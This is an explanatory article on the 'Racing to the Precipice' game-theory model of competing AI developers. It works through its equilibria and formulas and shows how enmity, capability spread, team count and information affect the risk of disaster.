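# The "Racing to the Precipice" Model of AI Development

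## The problem and the rules of the game

"Racing to the Precipice" is a mathematical model of a competition to build the first powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Each competitor can speed up by skimping on safety, and the winner may cause a disaster that harms everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model and derives formulas for the probability of disaster. The model belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, more competitors, more hostility between them, and better information about who is ahead can each raise the danger.

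The paper first appeared in October 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Carl Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow there. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper online in 2015 and in print in 2016.

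The model assumes that the first true AI will be extremely powerful, so that finishing first matters a great deal, and that it could be dangerous without careful control. Armstrong and colleagues do not argue for these assumptions, but cite earlier writers, including the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher David Chalmers on the power of such machines, and the AI theorists Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger. They then suppose that there is a definite probability of disaster, which rises as developers take fewer precautions. The mathematics is not specific to AI, and they say the model also fits other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage. That advantage is essential, because if the first powerful AI were one product among many, with no great prize for being early, developers would have little reason to race.

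### Why teams that fear a disaster might still risk one

The competitors are "teams", which may be companies, laboratories or states. The model explains why a team that fears a disaster might still take risks that make one likely, without assuming that the team is stupid or doubts the danger. No team considers any outcome worse than disaster, and each knows exactly how much danger it adds when it cuts a precaution.

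A team that skips a month of testing keeps all the benefit of the extra speed, while the harm from an accident falls on everyone. (Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality.) Restraint may also achieve very little, because a less careful rival can finish first and expose the careful team to the danger anyway. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, describes how externalities and competition may combine to produce a "race to the bottom", in which actors hurry to deploy a risky technology because they know a competitor may collect the benefits if they wait.

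A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that states will race even when catastrophe is probable, because they see certain defeat as worse. In the 2013 model, a team can make this choice without preferring catastrophe to defeat. It only needs to count defeat as no better than catastrophe. Certain defeat is then worth nothing to the team, so it prefers any gamble that gives it some chance of success.

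### The ideas behind the model

Each team in the model maximises expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 to her in any weather, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so she should take the umbrella.

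The numbers 0, 5 and 10 are partly a matter of convention. Her best choice stays the same if she doubles them all or adds 3 to each, because only the relative distances between them matter. Armstrong and colleagues can therefore set disaster at 0 and success at 1 for every team without claiming that all teams would enjoy success equally, since each team only compares its own outcomes with one another.

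A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose everyone at a concert stands up. Their feet hurt, and nobody sees much better than if everyone had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, so they all keep standing. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it need not be good for anyone in it.

A game is harder to analyze when players do not know each other's circumstances. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi solved this by imagining a lottery that sets both firms' costs before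 play begins. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own result. A strategy is then a rule that gives a firm's price for each cost it might have, and a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such rules, one per firm, in which no firm can gain by changing only its own rule. A racing team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' is in the same position, with capability in place of costs.

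The last idea is the information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. One of its examples is a crowd of fans who drive to a music festival and reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a hunch that is right two times in three. In clear weather the third driver can see the two cars in front, and if both turned the same way, he and everyone behind him follow them instead of their own hunches. With probability 1/9 the first two drivers are both wrong, so the whole crowd gets lost and there is no festival. In thick fog each driver has to follow his own hunch. About two thirds arrive, the festival starts, and the rest find it by the sound of the music. Armstrong and colleagues find that their racing teams, like the fans, do better when they have less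 information.

### The rules

A race runs as follows.

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which measures how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions at all. Each team's c is a random number, independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s.
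4. The team with the highest score wins, which means that it builds the first AI.
5. With probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, the AI is a success. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.

When a team chooses its safety level, it may know every team's capabilities, only its own, or none at all. The equilibrium is different in each case, and Armstrong and colleagues solve all three.

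The capability spread, µ, measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, since a team that goes from total safety to none adds exactly 1 to its score. With two teams and µ = 0.5, the gap in capability can never exceed 0.5, so the weaker team can always overtake a fully safe leader by giving up slightly more safety than the gap. If µ = 10, the gap is smaller than 1 in only 19% of races (1 − 0.9²). In the other 81%, the weaker team would lose to a fully safe leader even if it abandoned every precaution.

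All the payoffs follow from enmity, e, which is how bad a rival's safe success is for a team. At e = 0, the team does not care who builds the AI, as long as it is safe. At e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team | If e = 0.1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI is a success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI is a success | 1 − e | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
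| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Enmity above 1 would describe teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it aside.

A team that wins with safety level s therefore expects a payoff of s. A team that loses to a rival with safety level s expects s(1 − e). The loser's own precautions don't affect its payoff once it has lost, though they may be why it lost.

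### A race worked by hand

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5. Team A has capability 0.6 and team B has 0.5, and both know this. Both begin with a safety level of 0.9.

Team A's score is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and team B's is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Only the order of the scores matters, not their sign, so team A wins. Its expected payoff is 0.9, and team B's is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The chance of a disaster is 10%.

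Now team B cuts its safety level to 0.75. Its score rises to −0.25 and it wins. Team B's expected payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.75, although it has made a disaster two and a half times as likely. Team A's expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If team A then cuts its safety level to 0.8, its score rises to −0.2 and it takes back the lead.

| | Safety of A | Safety of B | Winner | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
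|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.90 | A | 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B cuts its safety | 0.90 | 0.75 | B | 25% | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| A replies | 0.80 | 0.75 | A | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Between the first row and the last, the winner stays the same, but the chance of a disaster doubles and both teams end up worse off. Yet each cut made sense given the situation the team faced. The cuts could also continue, because team B could now lower its safety to 0.65 and expect 0.65 instead of 0.40. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium this way, each reducing safety little by little in response to the others. The process stops when no team can gain from a further cut, and where that happens depends on e, the teams' capabilities and what the teams know about those capabilities.

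Teams may also never start cutting safety. In the same race with e = 0.1, team B at the start expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from losing to a careful rival. To win, it would have to bring its safety level below 0.8, and then it would expect less than 0.8, so it has no reason to cut. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the AI situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. The 2013 rules leave that question open. Cutting safety raises a team's expected payoff at some values of e and lowers it at others, so anyone who applies the model to real companies or states has to say which values apply.

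### What the rules assume

Armstrong and colleagues list several possible refinements in a footnote and judge that the simple model is enough to yield useful insights. The journal version is a little more careful. There Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added a sentence to the abstract which makes the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Later researchers have taken up that condition, mostly by changing one or more of these assumptions:

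- The best score wins for certain. A lead of 0.01 is as good as a lead of 5. Real research involves luck, and with luck in the race a small cut in safety no longer turns sure defeat into sure victory.
- Each team chooses once, and all choose at the same time. The back-and-forth between A and B above is a way of finding the equilibrium and is not part of the game. No team can watch a rival pull ahead and respond, or learn about the danger along the way.
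- Every team must race. Nobody can stay out, give up or join late. Armstrong and colleagues do discuss mergers between teams, but as something that outsiders might encourage, not as a move that a team can make.
- Only the winner creates risk. A footnote defends this: if a careless team produces a disastrous AI before anyone else, then that team has won the race. Fair enough, but the defence covers only the first AI. It does not help with a runner-up that finishes a year later with poor precautions and causes a disaster then.
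- All teams have the same enmity towards each other. Two friendly laboratories and a hostile third do not fit.
- All teams share the same view of the danger, and that view is correct. A safety level of 0.9 means a 10% chance of disaster, and everyone knows it. Real developers disagree widely about such numbers, and a team that wrongly believed a precaution to be useless would drop it without thinking that it had taken any risk.

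## 2013: solving the game under three states of knowledge

Solving the game means finding its Nash equilibria. When teams do not know their rivals' capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibria by supposing that a team lowers its safety level from s to s − ε, where ε is a tiny number such as 0.001, and comparing what the team gains with what it loses.

The gain comes from races that the cut turns from defeats into victories. In each of these races, the team's expected payoff rises from s(1 − e) to almost exactly s, a gain of about es.

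The loss comes from races that the team would have won anyway. The cut makes its AI more dangerous by ε in each of these races, so the loss is ε times the team's chance of winning.

The team keeps cutting precautions if the gain is larger than the loss and adds them if the loss is larger. In equilibrium the two are equal, unless the team is already at total safety and has no precautions left to add. The comparison ignores terms proportional to ε², which are negligible when ε is small (if ε is a thousandth, ε² is a millionth).

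### No information

In this case no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI research in 2013 was close to this situation. Teams knew what resources they had, such as staff and budget, but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it, so they could not tell how far their resources would take them.

Since no team knows anything that sets it apart from the others, Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which all teams choose the same s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n.

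Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. The cut adds ε to the team's score, just as ε of extra capability would. The team's capability was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to µ, so the cut in effect shifts that range to between ε and µ + ε. The team gains a slice of probability ε/µ above µ, where it is certain to beat every rival, and loses an equally probable slice between 0 and ε, where it almost never won.

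The gain is therefore (ε/µ) × es, and the loss is ε × 1/n. Setting them equal and cancelling ε gives

es/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, teams choose total safety. Every team has the same safety level, so the disaster risk is simply 1 minus that level:

- 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en
- 0 if µ is en or more

For example, with five teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the disaster risk is 60%.

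No large cut in safety benefits the team either, although a test with tiny cuts could have missed one. A cut of size δ raises the team's chance of winning by at most δ/µ, but it also lowers the payoff by δ in every race the team wins, including the additional wins. At the equilibrium safety level, the loss always exceeds the gain.

### Private information

In this case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extend the 2013 model to races between two states for a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They consider it more realistic for each side to know only its own capability than to assume the previous case, and give the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities left off most maps.

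As in Harsanyi's games, a strategy is now a rule, s(x). Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which all teams follow the same rule.

"Racing to the Precipice" assumes that a team's score, x − s(x), rises with its capability. Otherwise a more capable team would have a worse chance of winning than a less capable one, and would do better to destroy some of its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for two teams. Under this assumption, the most capable team always wins, so a team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have less than x, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. With three teams and x at 80% of µ, the probability is 0.8² = 64%.

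If s′(x) is the slope of the rule, meaning how much safety rises for each unit of capability, then scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x). A cut of ε therefore lets the team overtake rivals with capability up to x + ε/(1 − s′(x)). If every team had the same safety level, the limit would be x + ε. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a rival with 0.02 more capability has 0.01 more safety, so its score is only 0.01 higher and a cut of just over 0.01 is enough to pass it.

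The chance of winning, (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, increases by (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹ for each unit by which that limit moves up. So the cut improves the team's chance by

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹).

Multiplying this by es gives the gain. The loss is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. After setting them equal, we can cancel ε, µⁿ⁻¹ and xⁿ⁻² on both sides, which leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

This is a differential equation, since it contains both the rule and its slope, but a straight line solves it. Try s(x) = ax, whose slope is a. The equation becomes e(n − 1)ax = x(1 − a), so a = 1/(1 + e(n − 1)). Writing K for 1 + e(n − 1), the rule is

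s(x) = x/K, up to a maximum of 1 when x reaches K.

The equation's other solutions add a term that grows without limit as x approaches 0, and no equilibrium contains such a term. Larger changes do not raise a team's expected payoff either. If a team with capability x copies the score of a team with capability y, its expected payoff is highest when y = x. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that two teams have only one symmetric equilibrium here. Without luck, their formula reduces to x/(1 + e), which is x/K for n = 2.

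At e = 1 the race has the same structure as a first-price auction, in which each bidder makes a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A team's capability corresponds to the object's value to a bidder, and its score corresponds to the bid. The winner keeps the value minus the bid, which is c − (c − s) = s, and the losers get nothing, just as in the race. Safety is therefore the winner's profit, and a team gives up some of it to bid higher. Two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ should each bid half of their value, so two teams in the race should each choose a score of half their capability. With K = 2, a team with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a score of 0.6.

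Emery-Xu and colleagues remark in a note that without luck, contests like theirs become all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. This describes well how the winner is chosen in the 2013 game, but not the payoffs, because a losing team is no worse off for having dropped precautions.

To find the disaster risk, we need to know how capable the winner is likely to be. All n teams have less than x with probability (x/µ)ⁿ, so the winner's capability has the probability density nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ, and its average is nµ/(n + 1). If µ is less than K, no team ever reaches total safety. The winner's average safety level is then just its average capability divided by K, and the disaster risk is

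1 − nµ/((n + 1)K).

If µ is K or more, winners with capability above K are completely safe, and only those below K contribute to the risk. Integrating 1 − x/K over that range gives

∫₀ᴷ (1 − x/K) × nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ dx = Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

A single team with a capability above K would win safely, so there is risk only when every team is below K. In the result, (K/µ)ⁿ is the probability that they all are, and 1/(n + 1) is the average risk when that happens.

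### Public information

In the last case, every team knows every team's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that this might happen if states demonstrate what they can do, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, or if spies make secrets impossible to keep.

The test with tiny cuts no longer works because a team's chance of winning jumps instead of rising smoothly. A team that knows it is 0.001 behind can raise its chance from 0 to 1 with a cut of just over 0.001. It is easier to look directly at the laggard's choice.

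Suppose that the leader has safety level S and a lead of Δ in capability. The laggard has two options:

- It can accept defeat. It then expects (1 − e)S.
- It can overtake. It has to make up for its lower capability with lower safety, so its safety level must be just below S − Δ, and that is also what it expects to get.

Accepting defeat is at least as good as overtaking if (1 − e)S ≥ S − Δ. This simplifies to eS ≤ Δ, or

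S ≤ Δ/e.

The laggard is indifferent at S = Δ/e, where the extra risk it would have to take to win exactly cancels the benefit of winning. The leader can be as safe as Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, and it gains nothing from being less safe, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Any third or fourth team is further behind and would have to take even more risk to win, so only the gap between the top two teams matters.

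The race between A and B in the previous section ends when team A's safety level falls to 0.2. Their capabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, so the lead, Δ, is 0.1, and with e = 0.5, Δ/e = 0.2. The chance of a disaster is then 80%, and the expected payoffs are only 0.20 for team A and 0.10 for team B. With e = 0.1, Δ/e is 1, so the cuts never began.

#### What the laggard does

Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's safety level but not the laggard's, and an equilibrium has to specify both. If the laggard chose total safety, the leader could raise its safety level without losing the race, and Δ/e would no longer be its best choice. The laggard has to stay close enough to prevent this.

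Emery-Xu and colleagues supply the missing number. As luck disappears from their model, the laggard's safety level approaches (1 − e)Δ/e when Δ is less than e. If the laggard's capability is y and the leader's is y + Δ, their scores are

- leader: y + Δ − Δ/e
- laggard: y − (1 − e)Δ/e = y − Δ/e + Δ

The two teams' scores are equal, so the tie has to go to the leader, which can be thought of as ahead by an amount too small to write down. If the leader added any more precautions, it would lose to a less careful rival. In the race between A and B, the safety levels are 0.2 and 0.1, and both teams score 0.4. At e = 1, the laggard takes no precautions for any gap Δ less than 1.

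When e is less than 1, other pairs of safety levels are also Nash equilibria. Suppose team A chooses 0.15 and team B chooses 0.05. The scores are again level, at 0.45. Team A cannot add precautions without losing. Team B expects 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 if it loses and would get less than 0.05 if it overtook team A, so it keeps its safety level. The chance of a disaster is now 85% instead of 80%. In general, when Δ is less than e, the leader's safety level can be anything from Δ to Δ/e, with the laggard's lower by exactly Δ.

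We have good reason to set these other equilibria aside. Team B has chosen a safety level at which it would rather lose, since winning would give it 0.05 and losing gives it 0.075. It could switch to 0.1 and do at least as well whatever team A did, and sometimes better. If laggards never make such choices, only Δ/e remains. Emery-Xu and colleagues provide further support. They find that when luck plays some part in the race, there is exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies (those that involve no randomising), and it approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks to zero. Still, the 2013 formula for this case describes the safest of several equilibria, and the race could be more dangerous than it predicts if laggards behaved more recklessly.

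#### Averaging over the lead

The remaining step is to work out how large the lead is likely to be. A team with capability x leads by more than d if all n − 1 rivals are below x − d, which has probability ((x − d)/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging this over x, and adding up the results for the n teams that might be the leader, gives

probability that Δ is greater than d = ((µ − d)/µ)ⁿ.

The density of Δ is therefore n(µ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ, and the average lead is µ/(n + 1). When there are two teams and µ = 1, the average lead is a third of a unit.

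If µ is less than e, the lead is always less than e, so the leader's safety level is always Δ/e. Its average is the average lead divided by e, and the disaster risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is e or more, some leads are larger than e. The formula above would credit those leaders with a safety level greater than 1, which is impossible, so it would make the race look too safe. Adding back the average excess gives the correct risk:

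1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

### The same race in all three cases

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, so that K = 1 + 1 × (2 − 1) = 2.

With no information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Both teams choose total safety, so the disaster risk is 0. If µ were any lower, they would choose less safety. At µ = 1.9, for example, they would choose 0.95 and the risk would be 5%.

With private information, µ is equal to K, and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²) = 1/3, or about 33%.

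With public information, µ is greater than e, and the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1³/(3 × 2²) = 5/12, or about 42%.

These are averages over all possible capabilities, and individual races can look very different:

| Capability of A | Capability of B | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
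| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0% | 75% | 60% |

In the first two rows, team A has the same capability. With private information it can't tell how close its rival is, so it takes a 25% risk in both. With public information it takes a 60% risk against the strong rival and none against the weak one. In the third row both teams are weak. With private information team A knows only that its own capability is low, and it takes a large risk. With public information it can see that it is 0.4 ahead, as in the first row, and it takes the same risk as it did there.

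The teams also do worse when they know more. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the 2013 game to study a proposal for sharing profits from AI, and they calculate a team's expected payoff before anyone knows the capabilities. Each team wins with probability 1/n, so its expected payoff is the winner's average safety level times [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]. With two teams and e = 1, this factor is one half. In the example, a team can therefore expect 0.50 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information. Even if they cared only about their own success, both teams would prefer that neither learned anything about capabilities.

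### When slight enmity is enough

If µ is 0, every team has the same capability, and the least careful team wins. In this limit, any enmity above 0 makes disaster certain.

To see why, suppose that all n teams have the same safety level s, greater than 0. Each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety slightly wins for certain, and gains es in every race it would otherwise have lost. The cut also adds some danger, but however small e is, the team can make the cut small enough that the gain outweighs the danger. The other teams reason in the same way, so the cuts continue until no safety is left. Two shops that sell identical goods and have the same costs undercut each other's prices in a similar way until neither makes a profit.

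Teams stop cutting safety at s = 0 because they have no precautions left to drop. A team that adds precautions on its own loses to a team that has none, and the disaster happens anyway. Unequal safety levels can't be an equilibrium, because a winner that was less careful than every rival could add some precautions and still win. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the only Nash equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions, and in all three cases the formulas give a risk of 1 at µ = 0.

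This matters even when the teams are not exactly equal. With two teams, e = 0.1 and µ = 0.01, the disaster risk is 95% with no information, 99% with private information and 97% with public information. At e = 0.1, each team values a rival's success at 90% of its own. If e were 0, both teams would choose total safety.

With private information, a similar jump occurs even when capabilities differ a good deal. For two teams with µ = 0.5 and an enmity of only 0.01, K is 1.01 and the disaster risk is 1 − 2 × 0.5/(3 × 1.01), or 67%. Even teams that hardly mind losing take such risks, because the weakest possible teams start a chain of safety cuts. If everyone were fully safe, a team with a capability below 0.01 would still gain by cutting its safety, because it almost never wins and so the extra danger hardly affects it. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut as well to stay ahead, and so on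 up the whole range. In the end every team's safety level is almost equal to its capability, and all the scores lie between 0 and 0.005. A tiny cut then overtakes a large share of possible rivals, so it is worth making even for a very small prize.

Both jumps disappear once luck plays a part in the race.

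## 2013: what raises and lowers the risk in the solved model

The disaster risk can change with how widely capabilities vary (µ), how much teams mind losing (e), how many teams there are (n), and what the teams know. Each state of knowledge has its own formula. The table gives the risk for a range of races, to the nearest percentage point.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability spread (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
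|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

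With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% with no information and 67% in the other two cases. Doubling µ lowers these figures to 20%, 33% and 45%. Halving e has almost the same effect (20%, 44% and 45%), and so does having two teams instead of five (0%, 33% and 42%). None of the three changes clearly has the strongest effect, at least from this starting point.

### Capability spread

In all three cases, the risk falls as µ rises. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team has less reason to skimp on precautions if doing so gives it only a small advantage. With no information, a cut of 0.1 in safety raises a team's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points when µ = 1, but only by about 2.5 points when µ = 4. With public information, a larger spread puts the leader further ahead on average, so it can take more precautions without losing its lead.

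Although µ is defined as the highest capability a team can have, it measures how far apart the teams can be, because the lowest possible capability is 0. If a breakthrough added 5 to every team's capability, capabilities would lie between 5 and 6 instead of between 0 and 1. Every score would rise by 5, so the same team would win for any given choice of safety levels, and cutting safety would have the same effect on a team's chance of winning and on the risk of disaster. The equilibrium and the disaster risk would therefore stay the same, which means that a race between five strong teams is as dangerous as a race between five weak ones if the gaps are the same. With private information, the rule s = x/K would become s = (x − 5)/K, because a team's choice of safety depends on how far its capability is above the lowest possible one.

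The score can be thought of as time. Suppose that full precautions would delay any team by 12 months, and that without precautions the fastest possible team would finish 6 months before the slowest possible one. Then µ = 6/12 = 0.5. With two teams and e = 0.5, the disaster risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. If that lead were 24 months, µ would be 2 and the risks would be 0%, 19% and 23%, respectively.

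On this reading, µ can change for two different reasons.

The first is a change in the gaps between teams. A discovery that saves every team three months doesn't change µ, but one that halves the time every team needs also halves the gaps. µ then falls and the race becomes more dangerous, unless precautions also take half as long. The risk also rises if weak teams learn to copy strong ones, because this narrows the gaps.

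The second is a change in how much safety precautions slow a team down. If researchers found a way to take the same precautions in 3 months instead of 12, a 6-month gap between teams would correspond to µ = 2 instead of µ = 0.5. With private information, the risk in the example would fall from 78% to 19%, even though the enmity and the gap between the teams would be unchanged. Reducing the slowdown is exactly equivalent to raising µ. If total safety lowers a team's score by k units instead of 1, dividing all scores by k leaves their order unchanged and gives the original game with a spread of µ/k.

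Armstrong and colleagues are not very hopeful about changing µ, because they think it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest steering research towards technological paths on which taking risks brings little return. They do not discuss reducing how much precautions slow a team down, but in their model this would have the same effect. It also has the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which path will lead to AI, although someone does need to know which precautions work.

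### Enmity

Lowering e reduces the risk unless the teams have no information and are already at total safety, in which case the risk stays at zero.

Bova and colleagues suggest that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first may not bring an especially large advantage, or because the disaster may threaten a wider economy that the firm cares about. So e could be low between firms whose managers detest each other if the market has room for both, and high between firms on good terms if the winner takes everything.

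How much reducing enmity helps depends on what the teams know. With either no information or public information, only the ratio µ/e matters, so halving enmity has the same effect on risk as doubling the capability spread. In the table, two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 face the same risks in these two cases as two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1.

With private information, enmity enters the formulas only through K = 1 + e(n − 1). With two teams, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers K from 2 to 1.5, which is only as good as raising µ by a third. For two teams with µ = 1, the risk changes as follows:

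| Enmity (e) | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 1% |

With public information, the laggard gives up once it sees that it is behind by at least e, so most races are safe when enmity is low. No team can see that it has lost when information is private, and the weakest teams start a chain of safety cuts even at very low enmity. If there are only two teams and µ is low, a campaign to build trust would therefore reduce risk much less among secretive teams than among open ones.

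In the private-information case, enmity matters more when there are more teams, because enmity (e) is multiplied by the number of teams minus one (n − 1). For five teams with µ = 5, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 17% to about 1%. With two teams, the same change lowers it from 5% to 3%.

Armstrong and colleagues think people can work to reduce enmity, unlike the capability spread, and write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs." They suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects, and agreeing on common aims.

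"Racing to the Precipice" adds that teams that coordinate in this way could also agree to leave the Nash equilibrium, which would be most useful when the situation is particularly dangerous, such as when µ is low. The payoffs support this. Suppose two teams with e = 0.5 promise each other total safety. Each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If µ is close to 0, disaster is almost certain without the promise, so each team gains nearly 0.75 from it. If µ = 2 and capabilities are public, each team can expect 0.58 without any promise, so it gains only 0.17.

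The promise is also hardest to keep when µ is low. If the teams are equally capable, one team could raise its expected payoff from 0.75 to almost 1 by cutting safety slightly, so the agreement would need some means of enforcement, such as inspections or penalties, which the 2013 model does not include.

Following the advice to share discoveries may lower enmity, but it also lowers µ if weaker teams learn more from the sharing than stronger ones. Suppose two teams start with e = 1 and µ = 2, and sharing halves both. The risk stays at 42% with public information, because the ratio µ/e is unchanged, but rises from 33% to 56% with private information. Sharing safety methods would avoid the problem, since µ rises when precautions slow teams down less.

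### The number of teams

With public information, every additional team raises the risk, because the lead tends to shrink when more teams draw their capabilities from the same range. With no information, an additional team lowers everyone's chance of winning, so each team has less to lose by cutting safety. This also raises the risk, unless µ is so high that all teams stay at total safety.

The first few additional teams raise the risk the most. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 0% to 33% with no information and from 42% to 53% with public information. Adding a fifth raises it from 50% to 60% with no information and from 61% to 67% with public information.

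With private information, more teams can make the race safer. At e = 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two when µ is below about 3.8, and safer when it is above. According to Armstrong and colleagues, this is because only low-capability teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely one of these is to win.

This is correct, but adding teams also has an opposite effect. A team needs a capability of at least K to choose total safety, and K rises with the number of teams. When e = 0.5, K is 1.5 for two teams and 5.5 for ten. More competitors therefore make each team more reckless at any given capability, but also make it less likely that all of them are weak. The net effect on risk depends on the parameter values. The next table shows both effects for e = 0.5 and µ = 5.

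| Teams | Capability needed for total safety (K) | Chance that every team is below K | Average risk when every team is below K | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 9% | 33% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 12% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 43% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 17% |

Four teams are safer than two here, but ten are far more dangerous than either, so adding teams helps only up to a point. The benefit is also small in absolute terms, because the risk is already close to 5% when five teams become safer than two.

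Armstrong and colleagues write that with private information and low µ, more teams will certainly make matters worse, but their formula contains an exception. For µ below K, the winner's average safety level is nµ/((n + 1)K), and adding a third team raises it if e is less than 1/7. With e = 0.1 and µ = 1, the risk is 39.4% with two teams and 37.5% with three. The third team makes the winner more capable on average, and at such low enmity it hardly changes how a team of given capability behaves. The effect is slight, and further teams soon undo it.

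#### Mergers

Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations. Someone would also have to make sure the two halves did not remember each other's capabilities, since splitting helps only when capabilities are private information.

In the formulas, a merger reduces n by 1, and the merged team draws a capability from the same range as everyone else. Real mergers combine particular teams, and with public information the risk depends heavily on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and e = 0.5. The lead is 0.1, so the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

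- If the first and second teams merge and have a capability of 0.9, the lead becomes 0.6. This is more than e, so the merged team chooses total safety and the risk is 0%.
- If the second and third teams merge and still have a capability of 0.8, the lead and the risk stay the same.
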